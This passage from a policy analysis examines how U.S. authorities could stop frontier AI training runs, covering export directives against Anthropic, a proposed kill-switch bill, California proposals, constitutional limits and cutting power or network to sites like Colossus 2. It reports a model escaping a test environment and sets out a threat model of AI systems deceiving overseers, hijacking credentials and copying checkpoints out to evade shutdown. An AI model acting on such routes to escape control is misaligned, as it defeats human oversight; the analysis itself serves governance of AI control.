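| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the order promotes national defense | Days, if officials have a plan for the machines | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
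| Export controls | No, but they can bar foreign staff from the work | Same day, by letter | Similar to IEEPA, plus loss of the right to export |
| Court injunction | Yes, if the government has a legal claim | A day or two for a temporary order | Fines or jail for contempt, until the company obeys |

The $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act would be too small to matter to any of these companies. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so the fine would equal about 20 seconds of rent. The possibility of prison would matter much more, because the people who decide whether to obey would face it themselves.

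### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used one of these powers against Anthropic, which had launched its Fable 5 model on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to an Axios report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order*.

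CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. Fortune (2026) reports that the shutdown came late on the same Friday and that less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The interruption was temporary, and Anthropic released successors to both models in November.

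The government did not explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company had looked at a demonstration and thought the jailbreak trivial, since other public models could find the same software flaws without one. It still obeyed, but objected that a power to block unsafe models should rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

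Anthropic might have had a reasonable case for refusing the directive. People who use a hosted model receive its answers but not the model itself, which stays on the developer's or provider's machines. The Commerce Department did not yet treat renting out computing power remotely as an export, and a lawyer could have argued similarly that renting out a model is not an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

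According to Axios, quoted in 9to5Mac, the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. The formal order seems to have made the difference, since Anthropic withdrew two products within hours of receiving a legal directive.

The government could have approached Anthropic's cloud providers but wrote to Anthropic instead. The result came in hours, while Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off the Israeli unit. This is some evidence against the view that a cloud provider is the government's quickest route. Anthropic also removed two models and left the others running, which Heim and colleagues thought a cloud provider could not do.

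However, withdrawing a model from users is much easier than halting a training run. Anthropic only had to stop accepting requests for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive did not require it to stop any training, and the machines that had served the two models were presumably free, so Anthropic could have used them to train the next model sooner.

Compliance was also easy to check in June, because any customer could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. If the government had ordered Anthropic to stop training an unreleased model, customers would not have noticed whether it complied. Anthropic also expected to restore its products soon, since it called the directive a misunderstanding. A developer that thought it would lose its lead over rivals by obeying a stop order would have more reason to resist.

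### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

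In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, starting in January, which should help the bill if he has to reintroduce it.

The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) treats a developer's own hardware the same as rented machines. It covers any AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing". SpaceX could not avoid coverage by showing that it rented nothing, because the threshold is based on what the computing would have cost to rent.

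The draft does not cover models still in training. It applies only if the company already offers the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and a model in training has no customers or revenue. Read literally, the revenue test would even exempt a new model until the January after its release, unless the department counted successive versions as one system. For covered systems, a company must be able to stop inference (the use of a finished model), cut off users and shut the system down. The draft also suggests throttling a system's "compute allocation", but again only for systems it already covers.

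The Secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident "has occurred", and not to prevent a first one. Qualifying incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

That exclusion would have ruled out the best-known recent case. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken out of their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's sponsors cited this breach two days later, although Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the posted draft dates from July 13, before anyone had disclosed it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, either of which would have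 put it outside the bill as written.

The draft requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. A determined Secretary might use that power to add unreleased models. Developers would certainly sue, arguing that Congress wrote the law for finished products and that an agency cannot extend it to research by changing a definition.

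The bill might also stop a training run indirectly, because developers use their released models to help build new ones. If a covered model caused an incident and the Secretary ordered the developer to shut it down completely, engineers who relied on it to manage a training run would lose it. They would probably slow down, but they could switch to an older model.

The procedure for orders is better suited to an emergency. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This keeps evidence intact but also leaves the company able to start again. The department would verify compliance through on-site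 inspections and other means.

Fines for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, or $600 million over a 30-day month. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than twice that a month for computing. A developer that expected to earn billions from finishing a model might defy the order and pay the fines.

The bill would also let the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue for "appropriate relief". This would give the government a legal claim for an injunction, which it now lacks, and a judge could jail people for contempt if they disobeyed the injunction. If Congress extended the bill to training, this clause would probably do more than the fines to make developers obey.

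A separate Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block a model's release would likewise leave the developer free to finish training it and use it internally.

### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom has asked for a shutdown power that would reach further into development. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, told a state agency to study a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and have independent organizations keep checking that it works. The order also asked about permanently placing those organizations inside the developers' labs.

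The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

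That cap comes closer to a power over training than anything in the federal bill, because a developer could breach it without ever releasing a model. It is less clear whether the shutdown power covers training. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, describes it as a power to use when companies refuse to contain systems that go wrong. A model could go wrong in this way during training, but someone would have to notice. The recommendations would help by shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

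The recommendations are not law, but legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". The recommendations do not distinguish between machines that AI companies rent and machines they own, so building its own site would not exempt a developer.

A developer might gain some protection from a state's orders by building in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and a California court can still order a company under its jurisdiction to act elsewhere. But California's inspectors cannot enter a building in Texas or Ohio, and the state would need help from courts there if the company refused. Congress might also limit state power. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as introduced bar states from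 placing new obligations on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reports. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A suit over past attacks is very different from an order to stop training, but a settlement could include conditions on how OpenAI develops its models.

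### Constitutional limits

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) would be an obstacle for a President who acted without a suitable statute. President Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to issue it.

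Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought presidential power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, weakest when it went against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. Truman's case was weak because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

An order to stop a training run would intrude less than Truman's seizure did because the developer would keep its property, but it would still need a source of authority. Congress has not legislated specifically on halting training, so unless one of the existing statutes applies, such an order falls in Jackson's middle category, where the President's authority is uncertain. If Congress voted down a shutdown power for training runs, a President who claimed one anyway would be close to Truman's position. A bill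 that died in committee would weigh much less against the President.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown* on June 2, nearly eight weeks after he issued his order on April 8. A lower court had ruled against him in April, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The Supreme Court moved very fast by its own standards, but eight weeks is still long enough to ruin the schedule of a training run. An unlawful order could therefore do much of what the government wanted if the developer obeyed it while the case went on.

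The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the June letter it received, which gave no details.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that lets federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could ask for relief and get a decision within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day limit, but it lets the Secretary deny a petition by ignoring it, and a court might require an actual decision.

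The same amendment forbids taking private property without "just compensation". The government's best precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), which concerned its 1942 order closing gold mines so that their workers would move to metals the military needed. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. The Court had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), where officials had taken over a coal mine to avert a strike. A temporary order to leave chips idle looks more like the gold mine closure. Even if a developer won its claim, it would get money later, not the right to keep training. The sum could be large because these machines are expensive to rent.

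Developers would probably add a free-speech claim. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), because the ban targeted what the program did. An order to stop a computation is easier to defend than the restrictions in those cases, since the developer could still publish its code and discuss its research.

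The developer's speech claim would be stronger if the government objected to what the model might say. Ordering a halt to a run because the model would spread unwelcome political opinions would be censorship, while an order based on the model's ability to break into computers would be much closer to the DVD case. The speech claim is therefore unlikely to defeat a well-drafted stop order, but it gives developers some protection against an administration that uses safety as an excuse.

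### One company, one order

There is a good case that the absence of a cloud provider helps the government, although the argument tested here treats it as a loss. When one company develops the model, owns the machines and runs the building, a single order reaches everyone who has to act. Nobody can say that the decision belongs to a landlord, a customer or a lender. SpaceX's own work at Colossus 2 comes close to this, though a leasing company reportedly owns some of the chips.

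The developer's staff can also stop a run more cleanly than anyone else, because they know which job is producing which model. They can save a checkpoint, end that one job and leave the company's products running. No landlord or cloud provider could do all of this without their help. The June episode fits this view, since Anthropic took down exactly two models in an evening.

These orders depend on obedience from the company the government is trying to restrain. A developer that complies may lose months of work and fall behind its competitors, while a cloud provider that suspends a customer loses only some revenue. At SpaceX, Musk's voting control would make it hard for the directors to overrule him if he chose to fight an order.

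Open defiance is still unlikely. American companies rarely ignore a court order, because courts can punish their officers personally and the companies depend on the government for contracts, permits and the enforcement of their own rights. SpaceX, for example, launches satellites for the military and would put that business at risk by defying an order.

A developer that wanted to keep training would more likely obey in a way that changed little. It could sue and continue until a judge ruled. It could read the order narrowly and decide that its current work was "evaluation" or "fine-tuning". It could also stop the run in Memphis and resume from a checkpoint on rented machines elsewhere. The government would struggle to detect any of this from outside. Its best source would be an employee, and a large training run involves enough people to make a secret hard to keep.

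Cloud providers also have a financial stake in the developers they serve. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and SpaceX would lose a major customer if it cut Anthropic off permanently, so either might be slow to act. A provider's main advantage is giving the government a second company to ask. If Anthropic refused to stop a run at New Carlisle, officials could go to Amazon. If SpaceX refused to stop its own run, nobody else could log in to stop it, so officials would have to act on its electricity, its permits or the machines themselves.

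Premise 3 is that the remaining ways of stopping a run are slower, cruder or legally uncertain. An order to a developer that obeys is neither slower nor cruder, because it can work within hours and end only the targeted job. It is still legally uncertain, but so is an order to a cloud provider. If the developer resists, premise 3 is true, and the lack of a cloud provider matters a great deal.

Congress could make compliance depend less on trust by requiring developers to rehearse a shutdown and name the employees responsible for carrying it out, and by making those employees personally liable. The on-site verification organizations that California is considering could report within minutes that a run was continuing. If they also had credentials to end the run, they could stop it much as a cloud provider could, but there would be another set of credentials for a thief to steal.

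## Cutting off electricity and network connections

If SpaceX refused to stop its own training run at Colossus 2, officials could try to cut off the site's electricity. A power cut needs no password and no help from the developer's engineers, and a utility can open a large breaker from its control room in seconds. But many AI sites can generate their own power, and the laws that let a utility disconnect a customer deal mostly with unpaid bills and overloaded grids.

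In their October 2026 white paper, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. They see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown.

### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last of their six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The table lists all six in order for models in active use, with the reasons Colgan and colleagues give for why each might fail. The last column applies the same responses to a training run at a self-built site.

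| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail for a model in use | What changes for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Outsiders can see the site but not what it is training |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about | The run can continue without outside connections |
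| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's machines | The developer can end the job, if it is willing |
| 4. Shutdown of the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The operator is the developer |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation landlord | One missed path defeats it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | The run can continue, but copying the model out becomes harder |
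| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves to machines abroad | The result depends on the site's own generation |

A power cut matters only if the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues think they could fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people can't agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these problems at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown.

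The paper then identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power that keeps them running, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Their criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the officials who may order a shutdown but leaves the company to carry it out.

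Some of these problems are much smaller for a training run at one known site. The location of Colossus 2 is public, and its training run cannot move to a rented server in another country overnight, because very few clusters are large enough to take it. The paper also deliberately leaves out misuse by a human operator, because a court can order a person or company to stop. A developer that defied a stop order would fall under that exclusion.

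Backup power, on the other hand, is a bigger problem at some training sites than at any ordinary data center.

### From batteries to fuel

occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts* describes how several systems take over in turn when an ordinary data center loses the grid. Capacitors inside Nvidia's newest server racks respond within milliseconds, though they hold very little energy and exist mainly to smooth the load. Uninterruptible power supplies, which are cabinets of batteries, respond in under a second and typically last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start.

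The generators can then run until their fuel runs out. Many data centers store enough for a day or two and have contracts for more. A 100-megawatt site burns roughly 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour, so two days' supply is about 340,000 gallons, enough to fill 40 tanker trucks. A government could turn delivery trucks away at the gate, but it would still have to wait up to two days for the tanks to empty.

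This sequence has happened by accident several times in Northern Virginia. According to awesomecapital (2026), roughly 70 data centers dropped off the grid when a transmission line failed in July 2024, and about 40 switched to backup generators after another line fault in February 2025. In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that the data centers the substation served used backup power for several days.

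A data center that has switched to its own generators looks the same on the utility's meter as one that has shut down, so an inspector would also need to check the fuel tanks or the generators' exhaust.

A sudden disconnection can affect other customers too. The grid operator could manage the loss of load in Virginia, which was under 2,000 megawatts (MW), but officials worry that a larger simultaneous loss could destabilize the grid. The New Carlisle site alone uses more than 1,000 MW. A utility that had to disconnect such a site would want to warn the grid operator and, if possible, reduce the load in stages.

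Some training sites lack backup power because a training run can resume after an outage, and accepting an occasional interruption saves money. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the GPUs at its new Atlanta site have neither on-site generators nor uninterruptible power supplies, because the local grid is reliable enough. Cutting grid power there would stop the GPUs at once. At Stargate Abilene, gas turbines with a planned capacity of about 360 MW could keep perhaps a third of the site running if grid power were cut.

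### Colossus 2 without the grid

Colossus 2 initially ran on its own gas turbines, so no utility could cut off its power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the site had no utility power in mid-2026. Its electricity came from turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and crossed the state line to Memphis on medium-voltage lines.

Gaffney (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the Southaven plant had about 1,775 MW of generating capacity by July 2026. Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines there, an average of about 26 MW each. SpaceX installed them without air permits, relying on a state exemption that opponents are challenging in court.

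Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 946 MW. Adding 20% for cooling and other overhead gives a total load of about 1,135 MW. The turbines could therefore power the whole site and still have around 640 MW to spare, the output of 25 average turbines. The real margin is smaller because turbines produce less in hot weather and some are always down for maintenance, but a government still could not stop the site by disabling a few of them.

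#### How long the batteries would last

The batteries matter if someone stops the turbines or cuts the lines from Southaven. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, in a July satellite image. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) notes that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has confirmed the number or published specifications.

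A common version of the Megapack stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours (MWh), where one MWh is the energy that a megawatt of power supplies in an hour. If every unit at Colossus 2 is of this type, the batteries together hold:

720 × 3.9 MWh ≈ 2,800 MWh

Dividing by the site's load gives the time they would last:

2,800 MWh ÷ 1,135 MW ≈ 2.5 hours

Tesla's newer units store about 5 MWh each, so with those the answer would be a little over three hours. SpaceX is also adding more batteries. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported in November that 5.9 GWh were already being installed, which exceeds the capacity of 720 Megapacks of either type.

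| Batteries | Total storage | Assumed load | Time at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 units of 3.9 MWh | 2,800 MWh | 1,135 MW | 2.5 hours |
| 720 units of 5 MWh | 3,600 MWh | 1,135 MW | 3.2 hours |
| November 2026 installation, when complete | 5,900 MWh | 1,135 MW | 5.2 hours |
| The same, after the third building opens | 5,900 MWh | 1,840 MW | 3.2 hours |

The last row uses Epoch AI's projection of 1,531 MW of computing equipment in early 2027, again with 20% for overhead.

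All four rows assume full batteries that can discharge fast enough to carry the site. Tesla has sold the 3.9 MWh unit in a version that delivers nearly 2 MW for two hours and another that delivers about 1 MW for four. Cleanview estimates that 119 Megapacks supply roughly 120 MW at Colossus 1, which suggests the slower version. With 720 of the slower units, Colossus 2 could run at only about 63% of full load, but for nearly four hours.

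SpaceX could also make the batteries last longer by choosing what to switch off. If the training run needed 400 MW including cooling, and SpaceX shut down everything else, 2,800 MWh would power the run for seven hours. Anthropic, Google and Reflection would lose service first, and the run that the government wanted to stop would lose power last. In any case, the developer would have plenty of time to save a checkpoint and copy it elsewhere.

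#### The gas supply

Gas turbines need a continuous supply of fuel, and a site as large as Colossus 2 cannot store much gas. Small turbines use about 10 million British thermal units of gas to generate a megawatt-hour. At that rate, a tanker truck of liquefied natural gas would run the site for about four minutes, so trucks could not realistically replace a pipeline.

Closing the gas valve would soon stop the turbines, and the batteries would run out later the same day. Disconnecting the power lines between Southaven and Memphis would have the same effect. According to Cleanview, xAI told a court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

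It is harder to find someone with the right to shut off the gas or disconnect the power lines. SpaceX affiliates own the power plant, the data center and land on both sides of the state line. A gas company must honor its contract, and an interstate pipeline company generally needs federal approval before ending a service. The President can redirect gas under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 only in a severe shortage that threatens supplies for homes, hospitals and other essential users.

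### The Tennessee Valley Authority's contract

Colossus 2 may soon get much of its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electric utility owned by the federal government. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that on August 20 TVA's board approved more than 100 MW for MZX Tech, the SpaceX affiliate that owns the site. On November 29 Musk wrote that a new 500-kilovolt connection, still in progress, "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA has not confirmed that figure or given a completion date.

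MZX Tech will buy power directly from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whereas xAI's earlier supply came through the Memphis city utility. Because the federal government owns TVA, it will have a contract with the company it might want to stop. TVA's board did not disclose the terms, but the earlier arrangement for Colossus 1 gives some idea of what TVA asks for.

When TVA approved that supply in November 2024, its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said, "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes." TVA could still attach conditions, and LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports that one required xAI to develop a program for cutting its load during peak demand. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, that xAI planned to be "fully interruptible" and would cut its load to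 zero when the grid was under stress.

An interruptible customer agrees to stop drawing from the grid, often for a lower price, but not to stop computing. According to Novaknown, the batteries could let Colossus 2 leave the grid for four hours when TVA asks. A 2,800 MWh installation can supply 700 MW for that long, which would cover most of the new connection. An interruption under such a contract would therefore leave the training run largely unaffected.

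TVA would also need a contractual reason to interrupt power. If the clause covers only grid stress, TVA could not honestly invoke it because of a dangerous model. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people may sue TVA over its commercial activities much as they could a private power company. SpaceX could presumably sue for breach of contract if TVA cut it off without a valid contractual reason.

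The government has more influence over TVA's future agreements. The President appoints TVA's directors with the Senate's consent, and President Trump removed several of them in 2025. The TVA Act also treats sales to industry as a secondary purpose, after supplying homes and farms, so the "obligation to serve" may be weaker for a direct customer such as MZX Tech. If the additional gigawatt needs a new agreement, TVA could insist on a clause that lets it disconnect the site when it receives a federal stop order and requires SpaceX to shut down its own generation at the same time.

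Without a promise about the turbines, the new connection would make Colossus 2 harder to stop, because a government would have to cut off two supplies. This could change as the site grows. Mississippi has permitted 41 permanent turbines that can generate about 1,200 MW in total. If those replaced the temporary ones, they could supply only about two-thirds of the 1,840 MW that the site may need in 2027, and SpaceX would depend on TVA for the rest. A TVA cutoff would then force SpaceX to drop about a third of its work, though SpaceX would decide what to drop.

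The federal government may find it easier to cut off power to the Ohio campus, where it will own the gas-fired plant, according to Latitude Media. An owner can shut down its plant without first proving a grid emergency, though the supply contract would limit when it could do so.

### Who may order a disconnection

A private utility normally has to serve every customer in its area who pays the bills and meets its technical rules. State regulators approve its terms of service, which let it disconnect a customer for nonpayment, tampering or a dangerous electrical fault. It would also comply with a valid court order to do so. A state regulator could try to order a disconnection, but laws on electricity service give it little basis for judging an AI model.

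Grid operators can act faster on groups of customers. PJM Interconnection manages the high-voltage grid for all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, and for Washington, D.C. If supplies run short, it can declare a series of emergency alerts. At the highest level, Energy Emergency Alert 3, utilities may have to cut off "firm" customers, who pay for uninterrupted service.

Large data centers may come earlier in that sequence in the future. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that from June 2027 the grid operator PJM will cut off data centers of 50 MW or more during shortages. The data centers would usually get between 30 minutes and a few days of warning, and they would be paid. A grid operator can thus disconnect a large site within an hour, but only a shortage would justify this, and the operator would restore power when the shortage ended.

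#### Section 202(c)

The Energy Department has the broadest federal power over the electricity system. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy respond to an emergency by requiring temporary connections and "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The emergency may come from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as discretion to require almost any temporary change to the system.

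The Department of Energy can act quickly. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that the department approved one PJM request on September 1, the day the request arrived. From 2000 to October 1, 2026, the department used its 202(c) authority in response to 39 events, 23 of which were storms, heat waves or other weather.

An official who wanted to stop a training run might argue that a power to control "delivery" includes a power to forbid delivery. That reading fits the wording badly, because Congress wrote about getting electricity to people who need it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department has never used its published orders to test the power to make generators reduce their output or stop. An order to shut down SpaceX's turbines would therefore be new.

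A September 2026 court ruling makes such an order less likely to survive in court. The department had stopped the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from retiring it on schedule. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out one of the department's orders, holding that the power covers "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the department. The danger that a model might help terrorists make a weapon, however urgent, is not a grid-reliability risk.

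After losing in court, the department issued a seventh order for the same plant on November 13, which shows how a determined government can get around a ruling for a while. The owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). A government could likewise keep a data center disconnected by issuing a series of short orders while the center's lawyers challenged them one at a time.

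#### Orders to use backup power

In 2026 the department began using section 202(c) on data centers themselves. Its October 12 order allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort from October 13 to 16. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) attributes the order mainly to high demand during a season when many power plants and transmission lines were down for maintenance, rather than to hot weather. The department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation remained available nationwide.

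The order let PJM move "large-load customers" to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). For a similar order in the summer, PJM counted a site as a large load if its peak demand was at least 50 MW (The Energy Mag, 2026, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*). New Carlisle is in PJM's region and is far above that size.

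Under these orders, data centers were to use less electricity from the grid by generating their own, so their computers could run as usual. Such orders would therefore not help someone trying to halt a training run. News reports sometimes describe them as though they stopped data centers from working, as in the E&E News headline *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*.

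The federal government claims authority over generators that belong to customers. The text of a July order, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), covers standby generators and batteries at data centers even if they have no connection to the grid. It exempts equipment that serves a critical need, such as generators at hospitals, defense facilities and emergency call centers. If courts accept this reading of section 202(c), a future Secretary of Energy could argue that the power to start private generators includes the power to stop them. The Secretary would still need an emergency on the grid to use it.

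The orders have also had little practical testing. PJM came close to using the backup generators during the evening peak on July 2, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much any grid operator has used them.

Section 215A of the same act also lets the Secretary issue emergency orders, but only after the President declares that a cyberattack or physical attack has endangered the grid or is about to. Each order lasts up to 15 days unless the President renews the declaration. If an AI system were attacking power plants from a known data center, the Secretary would have a much stronger argument for disconnecting that data center. The power would not cover a training run whose dangers did not involve the grid.

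#### Texas

Texas has gone further than the federal government in preparing large sites for disconnection. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies mainly to customers that need at least 75 MW. Before the local utility connects such a customer after December 31, 2025, it must have equipment in place to reduce the customer's load when the grid operator has to cut off firm customers. OpenAI's Milam County data center should fall under this rule, but the parts of the Abilene site that connected earlier should not.

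The law also lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, tell large customers to use their backup generators or reduce their load in an emergency. Customers that can run on their own power will presumably do so. In January 2026, for a three-day cold-weather emergency, ERCOT obtained federal authority over backup generation at data centers, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

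Senate Bill 6 is still the best existing model for a physical stop. It requires that, before a site opens, someone outside the company has working equipment for reducing its load. To use this equipment for stop orders, a legislature would need to permit that use and extend the rule to on-site generation. The second change would be harder to pass because Texas encourages large customers to bring their own power.

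| Who acts | When they may act | Likely effect on a site with enough generation of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Unpaid bills, electrical hazards, a valid court order | The site leaves the grid and keeps computing |
| Grid operator | A shortage or instability | The same |
| Energy Department, section 202(c) | An emergency on the grid | The department may require its generators to run |
| Energy Department, section 215A | An attack on the grid that the President has declared | Could include an order to stop, but untested |
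| ERCOT, Senate Bill 6 | A supply emergency in Texas | The site can switch to its generators |
| TVA | Undisclosed contract terms | At Colossus 2, the turbines and batteries take over |

Every power in the table except section 215A is meant for a shortage of electricity or a fault in a particular customer's account or equipment. This is good evidence for premise 3, because the delay would come from finding a lawful reason to cut the power. The cutoff itself is physically fast, and at a site without generators it would be faster than most cloud providers' procedures.

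### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data center from the internet would immediately stop it from serving customers. It would disrupt a training run much less, because the run's traffic stays mostly inside the building and its data is usually on local storage. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, which would take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text, a small fraction of what a single rack of storage can hold.

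Engineers working from home would lose access, but they could drive to the site. The run might not need them often. Meta's run was interrupted frequently, but software handled most of the restarts, and Meta reported needing significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days.

Newer training methods depend more on network connections. Developers now often train models to use tools by having them search the web or write programs and rewarding good results. If those tools run on machines elsewhere, this part of the training would fail when the network went down. A developer that expected a disconnection could move the tools into the building or switch to other training during the outage.

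#### Keeping the model in

A network cut is most useful for stopping the developer from copying the model out before the power goes off. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 terabytes, which a connection of 400 gigabits per second could send in under five minutes. Officials who served a stop order before locating the cables would be too late to prevent the transfer.

Cutting every fiber line into Colossus 2 would not cut the site off from the internet, because SpaceX also owns Starlink, the satellite internet service. An ordinary Starlink terminal, sending data at 40 megabits per second, would need about a month to upload the checkpoint, but a hundred terminals sharing the work could finish in eight hours. An employee could also carry the drives out, so officials would need to control the building's exits as well as its cables.

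The government would have trouble finding a law for this, too. Under section 606 of the Communications Act, the President can order wired communication facilities closed after proclaiming a state or threat of war. In lesser emergencies, he has power over radio transmission, which would include satellite links, but not over cables. A court order against the developer and its carriers is more promising, if the government has a legal claim.

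#### Training across several sites

A network cut affects a training run much more if the run uses several data centers at once. Google trained its largest Gemini model this way in 2023, and Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin with dedicated fiber so that both can work on one model.

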